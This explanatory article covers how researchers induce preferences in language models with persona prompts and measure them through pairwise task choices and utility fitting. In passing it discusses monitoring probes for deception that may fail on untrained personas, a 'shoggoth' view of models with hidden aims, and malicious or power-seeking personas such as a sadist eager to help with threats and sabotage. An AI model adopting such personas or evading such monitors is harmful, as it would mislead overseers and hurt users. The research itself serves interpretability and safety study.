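# Inducing preferences in language models with persona prompts

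## What does it mean to give a language model a preference by instruction?

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who it is or what it likes. Researchers use such prompts to change what a model favours, then check whether its choices, ratings and internal states have changed to match. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested two openly available models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Each message gave the model two tasks, one about cheese and one about something else, and told it to pick one and complete it. Over many such pairs, the researchers recorded how often the model picked the cheese task with no persona prompt, with "You adore cheese" in front of the tasks, and with "You hate cheese" there instead. Compared with no prompt, both models picked the cheese task more often when told they adored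 cheese and less often when told they hated it.

The three conditions differ only in the text the model processes. Its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, stay the same. A shift of this kind, in which an instruction changes what the model favours without changing its weights, is an induced preference. A trained preference is a tendency, stored in the weights by training, to favour some options.

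### From text predictor to assistant

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) define it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. Each $w$ is a token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and the first $n$ tokens form the context. To produce a reply, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Every new token depends on the whole context, so one sentence at the top can alter everything that follows.

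Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a vast range of documents continue. One story in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) has Linda ask a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation must be grammatical and also reflect what Linda and David each believe and want. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate in order to make such predictions. In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. The result is the default Assistant, the character that a chat model shows when it has no persona prompt.

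A developer can also shape the character without further training by using a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user. Many chat models reserve a special place for it. Gemma-3-27B does not, so Gilg and colleagues put the persona prompt at the start of the user's message, before the tasks. Their default Assistant receives only the tasks. To check that having no prompt did not produce unusual preferences, they repeated the measurement on 200 tasks with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The two sets of preferences correlated at 0.975, where 1 is perfect agreement.

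Persona prompts vary in length and in how much they specify. "You adore cheese" adds a single taste. Other prompts in the same study are a paragraph long and describe a whole character, such as a mathematician with no patience for open-ended work, a slacker who prefers whichever task is quicker, or Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

### What "preference" means here

Researchers infer a model's revealed preferences from what it chooses to do. Its stated preferences are those it reports when asked, for example as a rating. Gilg and colleagues rely on revealed preferences. In their set-up, the model names the task it chooses and then has to carry it out, so its answer has at least some consequence for what happens next, whereas a rating has none. The two measures can disagree, and a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

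A single choice between two tasks shows little, since chance or the order of the tasks may explain it. Researchers therefore vary the order, collect choices over thousands of tasks and assign each task a number, called its utility, fitted to predict the choices. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same line of experiments, the utilities from one run on Gemma-3-27B correlated at 0.94 with those from three independent repetitions.

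That kind of stability justifies the word "preference", which here means only a reliable pattern of choice and implies nothing about feeling. Gilg and colleagues state that their experiments do not test for consciousness or welfare, and they do not take their results to show that models have experiences that feel good or bad. A model that avoids cheese tasks after being told "You hate cheese" has a measurable aversion in the behavioural sense, but the experiment does not establish whether it has one in any other sense.

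### Why researchers induce preferences in order to study them

With no persona prompt, Gemma-3-27B strongly favours mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests. Post-training is a likely cause of the avoidance, but the preference for mathematics is harder to explain. It might come from something developers rewarded, from the pre-training documents, or from some incidental feature of how mathematics problems are written. An outside researcher has only the finished weights and cannot rerun the training to find out.

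This uncertainty makes it hard to trust any instrument for measuring preferences. One such instrument is a probe, a linear formula that predicts a task's utility from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a description of the task. If a probe gives high scores to mathematics problems, it may be detecting how much the model favours them, or it may be detecting that they are mathematics, a subject the model happens to favour. Gilg and colleagues call the first kind of information evaluative and the second descriptive. In their example, an ice cream can be represented as good or as cold. As long as the model's preferences don't change, an evaluative probe and a descriptive one can give much the same scores.

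An instruction can help distinguish a descriptive probe from an evaluative one. Because the experimenter writes the instruction, they know what the new preference is about, whether it is positive or negative, and when it began. An instruction such as "You hate cheese" also leaves the wording of the cheese task unchanged. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a descriptive probe should fail when the context changes which tasks the model favours, while an evaluative probe should track the change. The procedure is like testing a scale with a known weight before using it on an unknown one. It can also test other measures, such as the model's ratings. If "You hate cheese" changes the model's choices but not its ratings, the ratings don't fully capture the change in preference.

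Testing both a liking and a dislike helps distinguish preference from prominence. "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese" both make cheese prominent, so a measure that responded only to prominence would move in the same direction for both. Tasks on other subjects provide a further check. Researchers call the tasks about cheese targeted and all others off-target, and a well-aimed prompt should change the results on targeted tasks most. Gilg and colleagues also use a tighter design, in which the persona prompt contains a ten-sentence biography and only one sentence changes, so the other nine cannot account for any difference between versions. In one version the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, in another the character finds them painfully dull, and a neutral version substitutes a love of vintage postcards.

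A persona prompt specifies the intended direction of a preference but not its strength, so researchers still have to measure the model's choices. Even the direction is unclear when a prompt combines a love of cheese with a distaste for mathematics and the task is a mathematics problem about cheese. Researchers also don't know how the prompt produces the choices, and the model may simply be treating it as an order to pick cheese. An instrument that works on induced preferences could still fail on trained ones if the two depend on different processes inside the model, so the test is better at identifying bad instruments than at confirming good ones.

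### Whose preference is it?

If a model picks cheese tasks after one sentence in its prompt and avoids them after another, it is unclear in what sense the model prefers anything. An influential account by Shanahan and colleagues assigns the preferences to characters instead. On this account, a description at the start of a dialogue makes continuations that fit the person described the most plausible. After "You adore cheese", the likely continuation is what a cheese lover would write, and a cheese lover would take the cheese task.

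Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it does not settle on a fully defined part in advance. In their example, a human playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model instead produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, so if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits the answers just as well. Using terms from a 2022 online essay, they call the model together with its sampling procedure a simulator, and the characters simulacra. A simulacrum can appear to have preferences, but they argue that the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions".

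They were writing mainly about pre-trained models. Marks and colleagues extend the account to models that have gone through post-training. On their view, pre-training teaches a distribution over personas, and post-training works like evidence about which of them the Assistant is. When developers train the Assistant to give a certain reply, characters who would give that reply become more probable and the rest become less so. Post-training still leaves a distribution, and the formal statement in *The persona selection model* allows information in the current conversation, such as a persona prompt, to narrow it further. If the account is right, trained and induced preferences are more similar than they look, because both come from changing which characters are likely, though training does this for every conversation and a persona prompt for only one.

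Preferences can differ greatly between characters. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma-3-27B's utilities under the Damien Kross prompt and found that they correlated at −0.146 with those of the default Assistant, so tasks that one ranked highly tended slightly to rank low for the other. A question about what Gemma-3-27B prefers therefore needs to specify a persona, unless something beneath the personas also has preferences.

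Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether a language model has goals apart from those of the characters it plays. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, in which the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant, like a monster wearing a mask. At the other end, the model is neutral, like an operating system that runs the characters, and all goals belong to the characters. In an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called a router selects which persona appears. The selection could serve an end that no single persona has, such as keeping the user engaged.

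One experiment by Marks and colleagues complicates the simpler versions of the account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. In one example, where heads led to a task that Claude favours and tails to one that it avoids, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards the favoured task recurred across 50 variants, while the pre-trained version of the model typically stayed near even odds. A preference that emerged in post-training thus appeared where the Assistant was not speaking. Defenders of the shoggoth view can reply that the model itself has absorbed the preference, and defenders of the operating-system view that the Assistant's traits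 have carried over into other text. Marks and colleagues do not think that such observations settle the matter. Gilg and colleagues looked in Gemma-3-27B for a common set of preferences beneath seven personas and found no clear sign of one, which is some evidence against a single hidden agent, at least in a model of that size.

A commenter on Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that the simulator picture is outdated because heavy reinforcement learning on practical tasks pushes models towards something more like a person, who can play any part but still has one central character. If so, there would be a reason to call the default Assistant's preferences the model's own that doesn't apply to the cheese lover's. Marks and colleagues say they did not have the impression that their account became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew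 substantially, but they accept that this could change.

Philosophers have treated the same problem as one of individuation, or which entity to count. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. They find three views strongest. One picks out the virtual instance, roughly a single running conversation, and the other two tie the candidate mind to a persona, either within an instance or at the level of the model. On the first view, the prompt "You adore cheese" in the cheese experiment can give an existing candidate a new taste. On a persona-based view, a sufficiently different prompt may bring in a different candidate. The Damien Kross prompt probably replaces enough of the character to do this and the cheese prompt probably doesn't, but it is hard to say how much a prompt must replace.

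### Who uses the method, and why

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, use induced preferences to test whether an internal signal tracks what a model favours or only what a task is about. Gilg and colleagues use them mainly for this purpose.

Safety researchers worry that a model may behave well as one character and badly as another. Developers train some monitoring probes to detect deception or other harmful behaviour, but the training can cover only some personas. Gilg and colleagues warn that such a probe may be inaccurate for other personas. Persona prompts offer an easy way to check for this before a model is in use. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused on the worst outcomes from advanced AI, studies malicious personas for a related reason. It treats a persona as a set of correlated tendencies, so training that brings out one may bring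 out the others. Much of its own work changes models through further training, and persona prompts are a natural comparison because they leave the weights unchanged.

Researchers in AI welfare study whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes two ways a system might qualify: robust agency, which involves pursuing goals through states such as desires, and sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think that both involve evaluative representations, so evidence of such representations in a model would be relevant, though far from sufficient. Whether a preference belongs to the model or to a persona therefore matters in practice. Gilg and colleagues argue that being the kind of thing for which life can go well or badly seems to require broadly consistent preferences,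 so they consider personas more likely candidates than the models that produce them.

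## How are preferences induced and measured in an experiment?

To test a persona prompt, researchers must measure a model's preferences with and without it. Gilg and colleagues adapted their procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 language models chose between imagined outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and answered with a single letter. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes. They class most of these data as stated preferences, because the model only reports which outcome it would like. Gilg and colleagues kept the statistical method but offered tasks instead of outcomes, and the model had to carry out the task it picked.

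### The tasks

The pool contains 6,000 tasks, each of them a single message that a user might send to a chat model. They come from five public collections:

- WildChat, a large set of real conversations with ChatGPT, from which the researchers took users' messages;
- Alpaca, which consists of short instructions and requests for information;
- MATH, a set of competition problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory;
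- BailBench, whose requests, many of them harmful, tend to make models refuse or try to end the conversation;
- STRESS-TEST, whose prompts set values against each other and press the model towards ethically doubtful help.

WildChat, Alpaca and MATH each supply about a quarter of the tasks, STRESS-TEST about 15% and BailBench about a tenth. The mixture matters because a task's utility depends on the tasks it is compared with. Without harmful requests, the default Assistant would have little to avoid, and a character such as Damien Kross would differ from it less. To test how much the mixture affected the results, Gilg and colleagues removed each collection in turn, along with every comparison that involved one of its tasks, and fitted the utilities again. The remaining tasks' new utilities correlated with the old ones at between 0.931 (without Alpaca) and 0.990 (without BailBench), so no single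 collection is responsible for the ranking of the others.

A general pool contains too few tasks on a narrow subject, such as cheese, to test a prompt about it. The researchers therefore wrote new tasks on these subjects and used them as the targeted tasks. In the simplest experiment, they wrote six for each subject.

### A single choice

Each trial consists of one message, which instructs the model to choose one of two tasks, complete it, and begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The text of both tasks follows these instructions. The opening label makes the choice easy to record, and the rest of the reply is the model's response to the chosen task. The instructions do not include an option to decline both tasks or declare a tie.

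Any persona prompt comes before all this. Gemma-3-27B has no system role, so it receives "You hate cheese" as something the user has written. Another model might receive the same sentence in a system prompt, with the developer's authority. A difference between two models could then come partly from where the sentence was placed.

Gilg and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, so a tendency to pick the first one adds noise but doesn't favour any task on average. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each pair 20 times, ten in each order. They found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". For example, when GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it chose "A" whether that was the money or the car. When the sum was $10,000 or $1,000 instead, its choice didn't depend on position.

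Mazeika and colleagues conclude that when the format forbids a tie, models express indifference by always choosing the same letter. They found that utilities predicted choices better when the choices were averaged over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into an even split. However, a 50% choice rate can then come from a model that wavers between two tasks or from one that always picks whichever task is listed first, and the fitted utilities are the same in both cases.

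### Which pairs to compare

Six thousand tasks make almost 18 million possible pairs, far more than anyone could run. Mazeika and colleagues devised a procedure that selects a small share of them:

1. Start with a random set of pairs in which every item appears equally often (twice, by default). Collect the model's choices and fit a first, rough set of utilities.
2. Among the untried pairs, find those whose two items have similar utilities so far and have taken part in few comparisons. By default, a pair must be in the lowest 10% for the difference in utility and the lowest 20% for the number of comparisons.
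3. Draw up to 500 of these pairs at random, collect the model's choices, and fit the utilities again.
4. Repeat. If too few pairs qualify, loosen the limits, and fill any remaining places with random pairs.

For 500 outcomes, the procedure used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* applied the same procedure to 10,000 tasks, with each task appearing in about 15 comparisons.

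Close pairs are more informative because their result is uncertain. If a model almost always picks a short story over a phishing scam, one more trial of that pair adds very little information. Under the statistical model described below, a choice between two equally favoured tasks gives nearly five times as much information about the gap between them as a choice between tasks two units of utility apart. But close pairs are also the hardest to predict, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well the utilities work overall. Mazeika and colleagues therefore test their utilities on separate, randomly drawn pairs.

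A persona prompt can widen the gap in utility between two tasks that the default Assistant values about equally. Gilg and colleagues fit a separate set of utilities for each character rather than adjusting the default Assistant's.

### From choices to utilities

To estimate utilities, Gilg and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Its simplest form is

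$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the model picks task A over task B, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the utilities of the two tasks. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve (with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below a given value. It converts the difference in utility, $\mu_A - \mu_B$, into a probability. This probability is 0.5 when the utilities are equal, 0.84 when A's is one unit higher, 0.98 when it is two units higher, and 0.16 when it is one unit lower.

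The bell curve enters because models do not always make the same choice twice. The Thurstonian model treats the value of each task as varying at random from trial to trial around its utility, and task A wins whenever its value on that trial is the higher one. Mazeika and colleagues give each option its own variance, $\sigma^2$, as well as its own mean. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the two, so

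$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

If every task has the same variance, the denominator is the same for every pair. Setting it to 1 fixes the unit of utility and gives the simpler formula. The random variation is a way to describe inconsistent choices and does not imply that the model has changing moods.

Researchers don't observe the utilities, only the choices. They fit the utilities by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the model picked task $i$ over task $j$, the quantity to maximise is

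$$\sum_{i<j} \left[ n_{ij} \log \Phi(\mu_i - \mu_j) + n_{ji} \log \Phi(\mu_j - \mu_i) \right].$$

Suppose a model picks a cheese essay over a poem in 80% of trials, and the poem over a spreadsheet in 70%. The fit then places the essay 0.84 above the poem and the poem 0.52 above the spreadsheet. This puts the essay 1.37 above the spreadsheet, so the model should pick the essay over the spreadsheet in about 91% of trials, even if it has never faced that pair. If it did face the pair and picked the essay only 60% of the time, no three values for the tasks would match all the results, so the best fit would be a compromise. A poor fit therefore suggests that the choices do not follow a single ranking.

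The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility would change none of its predictions. The unit of utility is also a convention, so Gilg and colleagues treat utilities as fixed only up to a shift and a change of scale. Before comparing characters topic by topic, they standardise each character's utilities to the same mean and spread. They mostly report correlations because neither a shift nor a change of scale affects them.

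This limits the study of induced preferences. If a prompt made a model keener on every task by the same amount, neither its choices between tasks nor the fitted utilities would change. Pairwise choices can show that a model has come to favour cheese over other subjects, but not that it has become more willing to work in general.

### Why percentages can mislead

The most direct measure of an induced preference is the change in how often the model picks a task. Gilg and colleagues use this measure in their simpler experiments, subtracting the choice rate without a persona prompt from the rate with one. It is easy to understand, but the same shift in preference changes the rate less when the rate is already near 0% or 100%.

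Suppose a model chooses between each of two hypothetical cheese tasks and the same rival task, and the persona prompt does not affect how it values the rival. Adding "You adore cheese" raises how often the model chooses the first task from 50% to 80%, and the second from 95% to 99%. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ converts these percentages into leads in utility over the rival. The first task's lead grows from 0 to 0.84, and the second's from 1.645 to 2.326, a gain of 0.68. The first change is more than seven times the second in percentage points, but only about a quarter larger in utility. A researcher who looked only at percentages might conclude that the prompt had hardly affected the second task, when its percentage simply had little room to rise.

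Converting to utility only partly solves the problem, because estimates near the ceiling depend on very few losses. With 100 trials, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 0.13 at a choice rate of 50% and about 0.37 at 99%. If a task wins every trial against its rival, its lead has no finite best estimate, because a larger lead always fits slightly better. Where possible, it is better to choose rivals that the targeted task beats about half the time before the prompt is added.

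Experimenters can also measure the change by repeating the whole procedure under the persona prompt and fitting new utilities. This takes many more trials but shows how the whole ranking has changed. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, utilities fitted under simple prompts about topics such as cheese and cats had a correlation of only 0.11 with the default utilities.

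### Four designs for the persona prompt

Gilg and colleagues wrote persona prompts in four designs to exclude some of the possible explanations for a choice that changes after a prompt like "You adore cheese". The simplest design states a like or a dislike, with one positive and one negative prompt for each of eight subjects (cheese, cats, classical music, gardening, astronomy, cooking, ancient history and rainy weather). The tasks are worded the same way throughout and both prompts mention the subject, so neither the task wording nor the mention of the subject can explain a difference in choices between the two prompts.

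The plain design does not show exactly what the model has come to like. A task about cheese may well be a recipe or a description of flavours, so a prompt about cheese might make the model favour that sort of writing rather than the subject. The second design puts the subject in an unrelated type of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, while the prompt is only "You hate cheese". Gemma-3-27B favours mathematics by default, so the induced dislike works against an existing preference. If the model picks the problem less often than before, the cheese must be the reason, because the prompt does not mention mathematics.

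In the third design, the prompt gives the model an attitude towards both a subject and a type of task. One prompt expresses a passion for cheese and calls maths "tedious and draining", and its partner expresses a love of maths and calls cheese boring. The researchers wrote a pair like this for each of 24 combinations of subject and task type, which made 48 conditions. To behave differently under the two prompts in a pair, the model has to connect each attitude with the right object, because both prompts mention the same subject and task type and both contain one like and one dislike.

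The prediction is clearest for tasks that match only one half of the prompt, such as a story about cheese or a mathematics problem about something else. Utilities fitted under the prompts that mixed subjects with task types stayed closer to the default utilities than those fitted under the plain prompts, apparently because the model still favoured mathematics when all else was equal.

All these prompts are short and contain little besides the preference, so a model might respond to "You adore cheese" because there is little else to respond to. The fourth design puts the preference in one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. It combines 20 target interests with two base biographies to give 40 comparisons. Each comparison tests a version with the interest against a version with the opposite attitude on 50 tasks. This design can also show how narrow the effect is, because the interest may be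 relevant to only one of the 50 tasks.

None of the four designs excludes obedience, since every one of them spells out the attitude that the model is supposed to have.

### Prompts that describe a whole character

In longer prompts, the preferences are part of a personality, and the researcher has less control over what changes. A name alone can also induce preferences. Mazeika and colleagues put sentences such as "You are Joe Biden" before their usual question and fitted utilities for a series of simulated politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The prompts mentioned no preferences, so the model must have supplied the politicians' views from its training.

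A researcher who compares characters also has to make sure that they differ. Gilg and colleagues tried 15 paragraph-long prompts on a sample of 500 tasks, grouped the characters by their utilities and picked one from each group. They treated two characters as redundant if their utilities correlated above 0.75. For example, they dropped a poet and kept Aura, an AI character that believes it has subjective experience, because the two correlated at 0.79. In the final set of six characters and the default Assistant, no two correlated above 0.51.

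The tasks at the top and bottom of each ranking are a rough check that the prompt had its intended effect. The slacker's favourites include a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. The mathematician's favourites include a problem about colliding steel balls, and a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends is near the bottom of the same ranking. Gilg and colleagues think every character's highest- and lowest-ranked tasks fit its prompt. The fit is less obvious for Damien Kross, whose favourites include a request to respond to a remark about standing up for what we believe in, though a short extract may leave out whatever made the task attractive to the character.

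### Controls

Adding any sentence to a message might change a model's choices, whatever the sentence says. The biography experiment controls for this with a neutral version, in which the character's hobby is vintage postcards. Comparing the other versions with this one isolates the effect of the interest's content and separates the effect of the like from that of the dislike. In practice, the researchers mainly compared the like directly with the dislike, which gives the largest difference. One reason was that, under the neutral biography, the model already picked some of the target tasks so often that an added interest could hardly raise the rate.

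Off-target tasks show how far the effect spreads, but some change in how often the model chooses them is unavoidable, because the model sometimes picks a cheese task over an off-target task it would have chosen before. A fairer test checks whether the model still makes the same choices when both tasks are off-target.

The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." serves as a control for the baseline. Utilities measured with this prompt have a correlation of 0.975 with those measured without a prompt, which is about as high as one would expect from measuring the same condition twice. Evidently, a prompt changes the model's preferences only through its content.

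### How reliable is the measurement?

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of 0.94 between repeated runs, which provides a baseline for judging induced preferences. If the utilities under a prompt correlate that closely with the default ones, the prompt may have changed nothing. The utilities under the Damien Kross persona have a slightly negative correlation with the default ones, a far larger difference than chance variation would produce.

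A correlation across thousands of tasks can be high even when the estimated utility of each task is quite uncertain. If the model compares a task once with each of 15 evenly matched tasks whose utilities are already known, the standard error of the task's utility is about a third of a unit. That is precise enough to rank a large pool but not to detect a small change in a single cheese task, so narrow experiments need more trials per task.

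The utilities also don't account for every choice. In the same report, even a perfect predictor of the utilities would have matched only about 87% of the model's choices between pairs. Some of the remaining choices are due to chance, and some may reflect preferences that one number per task cannot express, such as liking a task only in comparison with certain others. Still, random answers would not produce so good a fit. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to answers that a program had picked at random, the utilities predicted 50.3% of new choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. They also searched for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled formed a cycle.

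Mazeika and colleagues also varied the details of the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, barely affected the utilities, with correlations above 0.99. The number of samples per pair mattered more for GPT-4o. Translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors and relabelling the options all left the utilities strongly correlated. These results are encouraging for the method, but they come from choices between imagined outcomes by models without a persona prompt, so they do not establish that an induced preference would be equally stable.

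Refusals also make preferences harder to measure, because when a model declines to answer, the researcher doesn't learn which of the two tasks it preferred. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* includes a replication on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, which refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, 34% on security and legal topics and 26% on attempts to manipulate the model. Probes performed better on these topics when trained without them, probably because refusals had made the utilities of such tasks too noisy to learn from.

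Refusals hardly matter when measuring an induced taste for cheese, because models seldom refuse to write about cheese, but they matter a great deal for a character like Damien Kross, whose preferences concern the requests that models refuse. The model may also reject the character itself. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B the Damien Kross prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, the model declined in one reply to play a sadist and recommended empathy and connection. If the model does this when choosing between two tasks, the researcher records the default Assistant's preference as the character's.

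## Which wording induces the strongest preference: persona, experience or value?

A prompt meant to make a model favour cheese tasks can be worded in several ways. A persona framing describes who the model is, an experiential framing describes what dealing with the subject feels like, and a value-laden framing describes what the model thinks the subject is worth. A bare statement of liking or disliking is the natural baseline for comparing them.

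| Framing | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Bare reference | You like cheese. | You dislike cheese. |
| Persona | You are a cheese lover. | You are a cheese hater. |
| Experiential | Working on anything about cheese fills you with delight. | Working on anything about cheese fills you with dread. |
| Value-laden | You think cheese deserves serious attention. | You think cheese deserves nobody's attention. |

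We found no direct comparison of the three framings, by Gilg and colleagues or anyone else, so we have no evidence for ranking them. Several studies measure how far particular prompts move a model, and a few vary the wording in other ways.

The framings probably differ in strength, because none of the sentences in the table tells the model to choose a cheese task, and the choice is easier to infer from some descriptions than from others. It is easy to infer from the bare reference, because people usually choose what they like. The value-laden framing makes it harder, since a person may think tax law is important and still avoid reading about it. The persona framing relies on what the model learned in training about people of that kind. This can be enough to induce many preferences, as when Mazeika and colleagues obtained a politician's preferences from a name alone, but it may also bring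 in tastes that the experimenter did not intend, such as a fondness for wine.

Each framing could also be weakened for a different reason. A model trained to deny having feelings might respond less to a sentence about delight. A value statement can conflict with what the model learned about the subject, which is why the version in the table attributes the judgement to the model ("You think"). Without those words, the prompt would be an argument in favour of cheese, and the experiment would partly measure persuasion. These are guesses about mechanism, and they don't all favour the same framing.

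### How far known prompts move utilities

The usual measure of a prompt's effect is the correlation between the utilities fitted under it and the default Assistant's. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, this correlation was 0.11 for the simple topic prompts and higher for the prompts that set a subject against a type of task. For Gilg and colleagues' six paragraph-long characters, it ranged from about 0.45 down to −0.146, for Damien Kross.

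It is tempting to read these figures as a scale of strength, with Damien Kross at the top. But a correlation also depends on how many of the tasks a prompt concerns. Suppose that a prompt adds the same amount $s$ to the utility of every task on its subject, that these tasks make up a share $p$ of the pool, and that the default Assistant ranked them no higher or lower than the rest. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the default utilities. The covariance between the old and new utilities is still $\sigma^2$, while the variance of the new ones grows to $\sigma^2 + p(1-p)s^2$. The correlation is therefore

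$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)(s/\sigma)^2}}.$$

A large induced preference of three standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.996 if six tasks in a pool of 6,000 are about cheese, so the prompt seems to have done almost nothing. The same preference gives a correlation of 0.55 if half the pool is about cheese.

By the same formula, a prompt would have to raise the utility of six cheese tasks among thousands by hundreds of standard deviations to lower the correlation to 0.11. So either a large share of the tasks behind that figure were on the prompted subjects, or the prompts also changed choices between unrelated tasks, or the tasks' default utilities differed so little that a modest shift could reorder them. The first and third explanations are compatible with a narrow preference of ordinary size, but the second would mean the prompts were less precise than they looked.

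Under the formula's assumptions, the correlation can approach zero but can't become negative. To make it negative, a prompt has to raise tasks that the default Assistant ranks low or lower those it ranks high. The Damien Kross prompt does both, because it expresses a taste for harmful requests, which are at the bottom of the default ranking, and disgust at constructive ones. A prompt about cheese could not make the correlation negative, however forceful its wording, because the default Assistant has no strong view of cheese to reverse. The negative value therefore reflects which preferences the prompt targets at least as much as how well its wording works.

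Another pair of characters shows how difficult it is to explain such gaps. The earlier write-up tested a theatrical villain called Mortivex alongside Damien Kross, whom it calls the sadist. Under the sadist prompt, harmful requests became the model's favourite topic by a wide margin. The villain, according to the write-up, was "not in fact that evil". It gives no correlation between the villain's utilities and the default ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain. (The 0.38 that it reports for the villain measures how well a probe predicted that character's utilities, which is a different quantity.)

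The strongest wording also depends on the measure, because a prompt that strongly affects one may not affect another. The Damien Kross prompt reordered Gemma-3-27B's choices more than any other prompt in the set. But when Gilg and colleagues gave the model harmful requests directly under the same prompt, without altering its activations, it complied with none of them.

### The published prompts mix the framings

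The villain and sadist prompts both combine an identity, a feeling and a value judgement, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of framing. The villain prompt describes Mortivex, a "ruthless villain" who takes pleasure in chaos and despises wholesomeness. The sadist prompt describes Damien Kross, who feels "genuine pleasure when people suffer" and treats cruelty as an end in itself.

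The difference may instead arise because the Damien Kross prompt lists the kinds of request the character wants to help with, including threatening messages, toxic content and acts of sabotage. These match many of the harmful tasks in the pool, so the model hardly needs to infer what he would choose. The villain's love of chaos is vaguer, and stage villains in fiction often do little real harm. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require adding the same list to the villain's prompt.

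The other long prompts in the study are just as mixed. The table shows phrases from all six, sorted by what each phrase contributes. The statements in the last column, about which tasks the character would pick, belong to none of the three framings.

| Character | Identity | Feeling | Worth | Choice of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | "a mathematician to your core" | "no patience" | "genuine beauty in an elegant proof" | "always rather solve one hard problem" |
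| Aura | "a distinct AI entity" | "You feel diminished" | "honors your inner life" | "you would rather do the one" |
| Strategist | "consumed by the pursuit of influence" | "energize you" | "nothing but contempt for servile tasks" | "does this make me more powerful" |
| Contrarian | none | "Mainstream tasks suffocate you" | "something important is being ignored" | "you want the other one" |
| Slacker | none | "leaden reluctance" | none | "rather do ten easy tasks than one hard one" |
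| Damien Kross | "You are Damien Kross" | "genuine pleasure when people suffer" | "it is the end" (of cruelty) | "you want nothing to do with it" |

Some entries could go in another column, since finding beauty in a proof is both a feeling and a judgement. The last column makes it hardest to attribute the effect to a framing. The prompt for Aura even matches the format of the experiment, with a sentence that begins "Given two tasks" and says which one she would rather do. Such a prompt might work mainly because it contains something close to an instruction, and the identity, feelings and values around it might contribute little.

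The slacker and Damien Kross prompts both rely heavily on feeling, yet their utilities correlate at −0.27, the lowest of any pair in the set. The mathematician and strategist prompts have the highest correlation, 0.51. A prompt's subject evidently matters a great deal, which would make the effects of framing hard to detect.

The short topic prompts mix fewer kinds of wording but are no more useful for comparing them. A typical one tells the model that it is passionate about cheese and finds artisanal cheeses "endlessly fascinating", which combines a stronger form of the bare reference with an experiential phrase. The prompts that combine a subject with a type of task use the same emotional vocabulary, so a change of framing can't explain their weaker effect.

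Gilg and colleagues come closest to comparing wordings when they study lying. Two of their prompts have similar content, but one describes a character, a compulsive liar who finds accuracy disgusting, while the other orders the model to state the opposite of every factual claim. However, the researchers used the prompts to see how a probe's scores for true and false statements would change, and did not measure which tasks the model preferred under each.

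### What happens when researchers vary the wording

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on wording in *Framing Matters*, using decisions about other people's affairs. They collected 24,070 two-option scenarios covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each scenario or its options without changing the facts, and counted how often the model's decision flipped. They also tested plain paraphrases to separate the effect of framing from that of rewording in general.

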